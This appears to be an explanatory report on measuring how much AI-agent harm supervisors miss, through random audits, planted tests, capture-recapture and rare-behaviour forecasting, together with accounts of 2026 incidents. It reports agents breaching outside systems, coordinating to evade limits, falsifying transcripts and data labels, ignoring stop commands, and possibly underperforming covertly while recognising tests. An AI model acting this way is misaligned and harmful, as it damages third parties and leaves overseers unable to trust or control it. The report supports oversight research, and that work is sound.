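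Audits of commercial models often allow much less time and access than exercises with deliberately planted flaws. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its chain of thought on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo did not treat the low rate of falsification as substantial evidence about Astra's character, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

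### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo found statements of it in Astra's reasoning in 41.1 per cent of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. This recognition undermines the audit only if the model behaves differently as a result.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the runs it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. If it treats half the runs in an audit as tests, the audit will find misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of runs on average. The chance that an audit of 100 runs finds no misbehaviour then rises from 13 to 37 per cent.

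The bias can also go the other way, because a model may do something harmful if it assumes that nothing in the test is real. AISI put Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated, but AISI could not yet say how much this affected Astra's actions. AISI notes that models from other developers have wrongly described real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits. A supervisor therefore can't dismiss harmful conduct just because the model described its situation as a test.

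Auditors can discard the runs in which a model writes that it might be in a test. When OpenAI did this with its replayed coding tasks, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This works only if the model writes its suspicions down, which is less certain for a model that writes less. Gurnee and colleagues instead suppressed the activation patterns for words such as "fake", a method that does not depend on what the model writes.

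More realistic tests also help. OpenAI built its replay from real work and asked another model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. The judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's artificial scenarios.

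A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to do this covertly.

### Confessions

Developers could also train a model to report its own violations. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI have the model answer a request and then write a separate account of whether it complied with its instructions. The reward for this confession depends only on its honesty and doesn't affect the reward for the answer. In the invented coding task, a model that cheated would keep its 1 point and could earn more by admitting that it cheated. This removes the incentive the penalty created to hide cheating, but it doesn't discourage the cheating itself.

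The method needs a grader that can tell whether a confession is honest. If the grader misses the same violations as an ordinary monitor, it may reward false denials and teach the model which violations it can safely leave out.

There is some evidence that models hold usable information about their own lies even without this training. As a comparison for their probes, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to admitting rather than denying a lie when asked. Although all eight models had learned to deny a hidden goal, this measure separated their false denials from true ones about as well as the probes did, with a median of 91.3 per cent across the models against 90.8 per cent for the probes.

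A model can confess only to what it recognises as a violation. Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning the local ones, and the agent deletes the remote ones. The agent could confess if it had understood the request, but if it had misread it, it would honestly report that it had followed its instructions, and the user would still have to find the missing work.

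## Estimating the harm that no one noticed

If the user never looks for the missing branches, nobody will report the deletion, and an organisation that counts only reported harm will record none. It can still estimate how much harm its supervisors miss by auditing randomly chosen actions, planting known harms among ordinary work, or comparing what two supervisors catch. Harm that appears only across many cases requires other methods.

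### Random audits and the rule of three

In a random audit, reviewers thoroughly examine a random sample of the acts that the supervisor let through. If a share p of all the acts let through is harmful, the chance that a random sample of n contains no harmful acts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if reviewers find no harm in n acts, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

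An audit that finds no harm in 3,000 acts is compatible with a harm rate of one in 1,000. If the agent performs ten million acts a month, up to 10,000 of them could be harmful.

The rule also gives the number of reviews needed to find a rare harm. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 acts, an auditor who never misses it needs about 300,000 reviews for a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one case. An auditor with a hit rate of h needs about 3 / (p × h) reviews, where p is the harm's frequency. The lower two hit rates in this table are those of the monitor and the human testers in Anthropic's August study.

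| Auditor's hit rate | Reviews needed | Hours at two minutes each |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 300,000 | 10,000 |
| 89% | 337,000 | 11,200 |
| 13.6% | 2.2 million | 73,000 |

A clean audit is also weak evidence that a monitor works well. Suppose a monitor checks a million acts and catches 90 harmful ones. An auditor then examines 10,000 of the acts the monitor passed and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the monitor could still have missed about 300 harmful acts, so it may have caught as few as 23 per cent of them (90 out of 390).

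Auditors can save effort by sampling where harm is concentrated. In the earlier example of a million actions, 50,000 affected shared data and included 80 of the 100 harmful ones. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one harmful action, a perfect auditor would need to review about 1,900 of those 50,000, compared with about 30,000 drawn from the whole million. But the smaller audit would provide no information about the 20 harmful actions that did not affect shared data.

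A random audit needs a complete log to sample from and enough context to judge each act. Its result applies only to the version of the system that produced the log, so a major update requires a new audit.

### Planted tests

A planted test is a known harmful item placed among ordinary ones to measure whether supervisors catch it. The organisation decides how many to plant, so the rarity of real harmful items is not a problem.

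Airport security is the established example. X-ray machines can insert a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a passenger's bag, a technique called threat image projection. Screeners learn immediately whether they spotted the image, and the system records the result. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

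Screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the planted images on average, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, about 34 per cent looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, the weapon was placed where no attacker would have hidden it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65 per cent of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with it in a bag.

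Unrealistic images are probably easier to catch, so the 88 per cent figure likely overstates the share of real threats the screeners would find. Screeners might even learn to look for flaws in the images instead of weapons. The scores are still useful for comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that those who do better on planted images also do better on a certification test.

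Physical tests can produce very different results. In 2015, undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security got banned items through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*. The screeners' detection rate was about 4 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 12 per cent. ABC News described one attempt in which an agent set off a metal detector, but the screeners who patted him down missed the fake explosive taped to his back.

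The 4 per cent is not directly comparable with the 88 per cent, because the investigators tested the whole checkpoint and were trying to defeat it. Outsiders cannot examine the difference closely, because the validated results of the covert tests are secret, as the department's Office of Inspector General told a congressional committee (DHS OIG, 2015).

Tests that plant attacks for AI monitors to find have similar limits. Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen Claude Code's monitor. On a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the new monitor caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

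Anthropic warns against treating 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted. The attacks could be harder to catch than real harm because Apollo designed them to find weaknesses, or easier because real overreach often looks like ordinary helpfulness. In Anthropic's March tests, the monitor missed real overreach about three times as often as it missed artificial data leaks.

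If the planted items are realistic, the share that reviewers catch can be used to estimate how much real harm they miss. Reviewers who catch 60 per cent of planted items and 30 real harms in a month have probably missed about 20 real harms, because 30 / 0.6 is 50. But if the planted items are easier to spot than real harms, and reviewers catch only 30 per cent of the real ones, they have missed about 70.

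Planting items can also change how people search. In an experiment from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people looked for a T or an O among similar shapes, and each letter appeared in 10 per cent of ordinary trials. When the researchers added 50 trials containing just one of the letters, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. In a further experiment, eye tracking showed that people tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often.

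Reviewers who get only planted deletion commands might improve at catching deletions and still miss data leaks. An organisation should plant examples of every kind of harm it wants to measure, but rarely enough that reviewers do not expect them. Planting so rarely makes measurement slow. One planted item a week gives 52 results a year, and a 90 per cent hit rate on 52 items has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

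### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture estimates a total from two incomplete counts. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a later catch has marks. In supervision, two supervisors, A and B, separately review the same acts:

estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

Suppose A catches 40 harmful acts and B catches 50, and 20 of these were caught by both. A caught 20 of B's 50, which suggests that A catches 40 per cent of all harmful acts. If so, there were about 100 in total. A and B found 70 between them, so they missed about 30.

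The formula assumes that the two supervisors' errors are independent. The results from Anthropic's testers and monitor allow a check of this assumption, because the researchers knew that all 1,053 planted commands were dangerous:

| | Monitor caught | Monitor missed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People caught | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| People missed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Someone who knew only what people and the monitor had each caught would estimate 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands in total. People and the monitor caught 943 between them, so the estimate implies that 35 escaped both, but 110 actually did.

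The estimate is too low because people and the monitor tended to miss the same commands. People caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that the monitor caught, but only 5.2 per cent of those it missed. The formula applies the 14.6 per cent rate to all of them. Even though the correlation between the two sets of verdicts is only about 0.09, where 1 would mean that they always agreed, the estimate leaves out about two-thirds of the commands that escaped both. Chance could move the estimate by roughly 30 either way, which is not enough to explain a shortfall of 75.

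Adding human review to the monitor would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught only from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If reviewers had caught the monitor's misses at the same rate as they caught dangerous commands overall, they would have added about 16 rather than 6. More attentive reviewers could add more, but only if they notice the kinds of danger that the monitor misses.

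The error is worse if a person reviews only what a monitor has flagged. The monitor has then already caught everything the person catches, so the formula implies that the monitor missed nothing. If supervisors specialise, the estimate can instead be too high, because one that mostly catches data leaks and another that mostly catches deletions will have few catches in common.

Capture–recapture needs two supervisors who review the same acts without seeing each other's verdicts, and someone to confirm that the flagged acts were harmful. If both supervisors tend to find the same cases easy, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

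### Patterns across many cases

To find out whether the benefits program wrongly refuses people born abroad more often than others, the office needs to know what the program decided in each case, what the correct decision was, and whether the applicant was born abroad.

Establishing the correct decision in each case takes the most work. The office can easily compare the two groups' overall refusal rates, but those also reflect differences in eligibility. To find the wrongful refusals, caseworkers would have to decide a random sample of cases again themselves. The office may also have no record of where people were born.

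Gaube and colleagues describe such monitoring as using data from days or weeks, but a small gap between rates can take much longer to detect. At the program's wrongful refusal rates of 10 and 2 per cent, one month of the office's cases would usually show a clear difference. If the rates were 3 and 2 per cent, the office would need about three years of cases for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one.

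Unfair treatment can also affect a single applicant without changing a group's average. Baum, Biewer and colleagues, in *Taming the AI Monster*, propose a monitor for such cases. In their example, a university program scores applicants for a doctorate using their grades, a test result and the ranking of their last institution. For each real applicant, the monitor invents similar ones and runs them through the program. It raises a flag if

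difference in scores > f(difference between applicants)

Here f is a function that sets how much scores may differ for applicants who differ by a given amount. If a tiny change in grades moves an applicant's score from 71 points to 58, and f allows a change of three points, the monitor alerts the person overseeing admissions. That person still has to decide whether the drop is justified.

The monitor needs no other real applicants and no access to the program's inner workings, but it must be allowed to run invented cases, and people have to choose f and decide what makes two applicants similar. It could miss a penalty that increases smoothly as an institution's ranking falls, because similar applicants would still get similar scores. Comparing groups would be more likely to reveal such a penalty.

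An AI company could look for patterns across millions of user sessions without its staff having to read them all. To protect privacy, a model could summarise each session without names or other identifying details. Software would then group similar summaries, and analysts would see only a description of each group and its size. They might learn that hundreds of people are asking how to recover deleted branches, even if each person thinks their own case is isolated.

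This method needs a large store of sessions, a legal basis for analysing them, and summaries that mention the relevant event. It is poorly suited to rare harm, because the company would normally hide very small groups, which could identify people. If analysts see only groups of at least 50 sessions, a harm that occurs in one session in 100,000 will appear only after about five million sessions, and only if the software puts nearly all the cases in the same group.

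Other harm results from a sequence of acts that are each harmless on their own. An agent might be allowed to read payroll files, write summaries and email suppliers, but not to send payroll data to a supplier. To detect such a transfer, a monitor has to track where information came from and where it goes, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor did for the auditor's invoices. It also needs a rule about what must not happen, because checking every combination of acts quickly becomes impractical. A session of 200 acts contains 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million sets of three.

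When harm builds up slowly, a monitor can accumulate weak evidence. Suppose an agent copies customer records one at a time, and each copy is 1.2 times as likely when the agent is leaking data as when it is doing ordinary work. One copy is very weak evidence, but thirty give a likelihood ratio of 1.2³⁰, or about 237, if each is independent evidence. Often they aren't independent, because one legitimate request to export a customer list would explain all thirty. The monitor therefore needs the user's request and a chronological log that connects the relevant sessions, agents and accounts.

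### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A developer may want to know about rare harm before a model has enough users to produce it. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that received a safe answer in testing may still have, say, a one in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this probability for each test query and uses the ten highest values to forecast the highest probability among many more queries.

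To do so, they convert each p into a score and fit a straight line:

- ψ = −ln(−ln p)
- ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here one query in n has a score of at least ψ, and a and b are the constants that make the line fit best. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect the highest scores to follow a straight line.

The calculation is easier to follow in powers of ten. If p is written as 10⁻ᵏ, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies k by the same fraction. In this invented example the fraction is three-quarters:

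| Queries | k for the riskiest query | Its chance of a harmful answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 (tested) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (tested) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.69 | 2.1% |

Harm can also be likely across many queries even when no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

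Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic models using requests for information about dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 per cent of cases. Across all their tests of this kind, the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on the whole range of queries. They also forecast how often different instructions would lead a model to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, though only in multiple-choice questions.

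A forecast that may be off by a factor of ten leaves a wide margin for deciding whether to release a model, but it is more informative than a test that found no harm. The forecast needs test queries that resemble those real users will send, so it can fail if people start using the model differently. It also relies on only ten values, so a different set of test queries can change it considerably. The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but not for the billions of queries that a popular model receives.

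Measuring p is also expensive, since someone may have to sample thousands of answers to one query. For most of their tests, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability of one particular harmful text, which is cheaper but leaves out other harmful answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a more direct method. They alter a model's activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, and sample from this altered version. They then correct for the alteration by giving each harmful answer a weight:

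weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers sampled. If half of the altered model's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original model's rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or one in 10,000. In the researchers' tests, 500 samples could be enough to estimate a rate of about that size. By the rule of three, ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 samples just to have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

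Angell and colleagues also showed that a single answer can be misleading. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. One Llama model answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74 per cent harmfully at least once. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording does not reliably predict how the model will respond to others.

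Like a probe, the method needs access to the model's internals. It also needs an automated judge to identify harmful answers. If the judge misses a kind of harm, the estimate for that harm will be too low, however many answers the researchers sample.

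## How harmful actions by AI systems have come to light

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Both companies kept detailed logs, which show when each breach began and how long it took anyone to notice. Older government systems harmed people for years before the authorities responded.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

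In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

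According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had already noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test and found that the agents were using a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

On 5 July, after agents overloaded an internal software service, responders discovered that agents had also gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted the requests agents could make to it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders of the July response did not know about the earlier board or understand why the agents' communication mattered.

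The first two of the five steps from a harmful act to its remedy worked, because the agents left traces and people saw them. Recognition failed on 27 June, when staff understood what the agents were doing but did not think it serious enough to stop. On 5 July the responders intervened, but they treated the problem as a compromised service rather than a group of agents working together.

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring used a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company published its account on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

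On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to investigate activity on its own network. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI realised from this exchange that its own agents were responsible.

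OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' chains of thought, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, the company used what it learned from the incident to make its monitor better at catching this behaviour, so the same incident may be too easy a test. An alert also does not guarantee a response, since staff had received an alert two weeks before the attack.

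A new rule at OpenAI may help more. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The amount of disruption will depend on how many of the alerts are false.

The account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, but the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation process. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls "often-unreliable".

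### Breaches that nobody noticed for months

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it internally by 12 August.

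The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the message went to an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email.

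The email came 84 days after the breach. Better monitoring could have shortened the 55 days it took OpenAI to record the breach, but not the 29 days between that record and the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

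On 23 July, prompted by what had happened at OpenAI, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 past runs of its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

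Anthropic notified the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. In one incident, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry. The registry's automatic security checks removed the package after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real systems. The checks limited the damage, but Anthropic still did not know that its model was the source.

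The transcripts contained strong clues. In all four runs of one incident, the model eventually wrote that the system it was attacking appeared to be real, and it carried on. Anthropic acknowledges that watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Six of the 141,006 runs were involved in the three incidents. A reviewer picking runs at random would have needed to examine about 55,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the six. Anthropic needed about a day because it knew from OpenAI's disclosure to look for agents reaching the internet from a test that should have been sealed. A search like that is efficient, but it will not find a type of harm that nobody has thought of.

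### Slow harm to people with little power

Hugging Face had a security team and could publish what it found. People accused of benefit fraud usually have neither advantage.

In October 2013 Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud in unemployment benefit claims. It could find someone guilty without an employee reviewing the case. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of these decisions, issued up to August 2015, and found that about 93 per cent were wrong. It had imposed penalties of up to four times the disputed amount and taken money from people's wages and tax refunds.

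MiDAS sent many of its notices to online accounts that people no longer checked, so some learned they had been accused only when the state took their money. Each appeal looked like a dispute over a single decision. Lawyers who represented many of the accused saw the pattern when they compared cases, and a federal lawsuit and press coverage followed in 2015.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud between the mid-2000s and 2019. Officials and harsh rules caused much of the harm, but from 2013 a risk-scoring program also helped choose whose claims to check, and it counted not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of more than 200 families. That year Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote a memo recommending compensation for them.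 Her superiors did not act on the memo, which became public only in 2020. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

| Case | Harm began | Responsible organisation learned of it | Who or what noticed | Main failure in supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring | Staff did not recognise how serious earlier warnings were |
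| OpenAI's agent and Medicare | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August 2026 | OpenAI's review of old runs | Nobody saw the trace at the time |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April 2026 (earliest) | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic's review of old runs | Nobody saw the trace at the time |
| Michigan unemployment benefits | October 2013 | 2015 at the latest | Claimants and their lawyers | Officials did not recognise a pattern |
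| Dutch childcare benefits | Mid-2000s | 2017 at the latest | Parents, lawyers, the ombudsman and journalists | Officials who knew did not intervene |

In the last two cases, it is hard to say when the organisation "learned" of the problem, because people had been reporting individual errors to it for years.

### What share did supervisors catch?

The first three rows of the table cover five breaches by AI agents. Supervisors did not stop any of them in progress. The companies that ran the agents later found four in their own logs, and the victim found the other. Designated supervisors therefore caught either none or four of the five, depending on whether finding a breach weeks later counts. The lower figure is more relevant to reducing harm, although a late discovery still lets victims repair the damage and change their passwords.

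These discoveries were linked. Hugging Face detected the attack, OpenAI disclosed its part in it, and that disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI also found the Medicare breach through the wider search that followed. OpenAI's own alert of 19 July might eventually have led to the same searches, but finding four breaches in logs does not show that either company's routine checks would have uncovered them.

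Each way of discovering harm has a weakness. Victims have a strong reason to look for an intrusion, but in three of the five cases direct evidence shows that they had missed it or might never have found it. A log review can find harm that victims miss, but only if someone decides to do one. Complaints reveal harm that an organisation has not thought to measure, but people can complain only if they know that a system has harmed them and have the means to object.

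Outsiders sometimes catch harm before it spreads. During test runs by the UK AI Security Institute between 25 and 28 July, malicious code was rejected by a human maintainer, who decides which changes enter a software project. Maintainers check contributions regardless of who wrote them, so this safeguard did not depend on anyone knowing that an AI system was involved.

### Only discovered cases can be counted

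A list of known incidents omits harm that nobody found. It also tends to omit harm that supervisors stopped early, because a blocked command rarely becomes news. Suppose two companies' agents each attempt 100 harmful acts. At one company, supervisors stop 90, and outsiders later discover five of the 10 that get through. At the other, supervisors stop 10, and outsiders discover five of the remaining 90. Both companies have five public incidents, even though their supervisors' hit rates are 90 per cent and 10 per cent.

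The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that the company is spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of about 50 petabytes of data. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A company that searched less would probably find fewer incidents, but that would be weak evidence of how its agents had behaved.

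Publication dates can mislead in a similar way. In September, Google confirmed an incident from a May test of its Gemini model, but the four-month gap does not measure how long the company took to notice the incident.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a more systematic record, with 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Twenty-one come from documents that Anthropic published about its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 18 come from METR's own tests, where it selected the most interesting from a larger number of cheating attempts. Anthropic may account for so many cases only because it published more detail.

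METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report. It also says that no agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. However, the list is less likely to include incidents in which an agent did erase the evidence. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some reason for concern, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

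The record therefore cannot show what share of harmful actions oversight catches, only that a particular failure is possible and where it occurred. Estimating how often such failures happen requires random audits or planted tests.

### Detection without authority

In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (2026), Ranjit Singh argues that evidence of a failure has to reach people with the authority to intervene. He draws on *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report he wrote with Samir Passi. He points out that in the Hugging Face case, a researcher reading a transcript could see odd behaviour by a model, a security tool could register suspicious network activity, and an engineer could see a failing service. Each sign was partial and suggested a different response. More monitoring would have produced more records without necessarily connecting them.

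Singh also worries about the decision to restart. He cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, which describes how engineers and managers repeatedly judged technical problems manageable until they came to seem acceptable. Fixing a broken service can have the same effect if people treat the repair as reason enough to continue. Singh wants a safety team to assess the findings of both research and security staff before testing resumes, and to have the power to withhold approval. The company would have to record its reasons so that others could examine them.

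The Dutch case supports his argument most directly, because Palmen had recognised the wrong and said how to put it right but could not order compensation. A single user can also lack authority. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher at Meta whose agent began deleting her emails in bulk. She noticed and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop, but it continued until she shut down the process herself. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had epistemic access from the start but gained causal power only when she reached a control that could stop the agent.

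The argument fits the Medicare and Anthropic breaches less well. Nobody had noticed them, so a safety team with full authority would have had nothing to act on. Even at OpenAI, lack of authority was only part of the problem. The responders in July were able to take a service offline, and did, but their leaders did not know what colleagues had seen in May and June. More power would not have helped them without that information.

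The main attraction of Singh's proposed team is that it would have both the knowledge and the power. But it would face the same pressures as other supervisors, plus the expense of stopping a major test. Singh's requirement to record the reasons for a restart could counter some of that pressure, especially if outside evaluators can read them. He wants those evaluators to be able to examine the company's decisions as well as its agents' behaviour, which METR's agreed scope did not allow.
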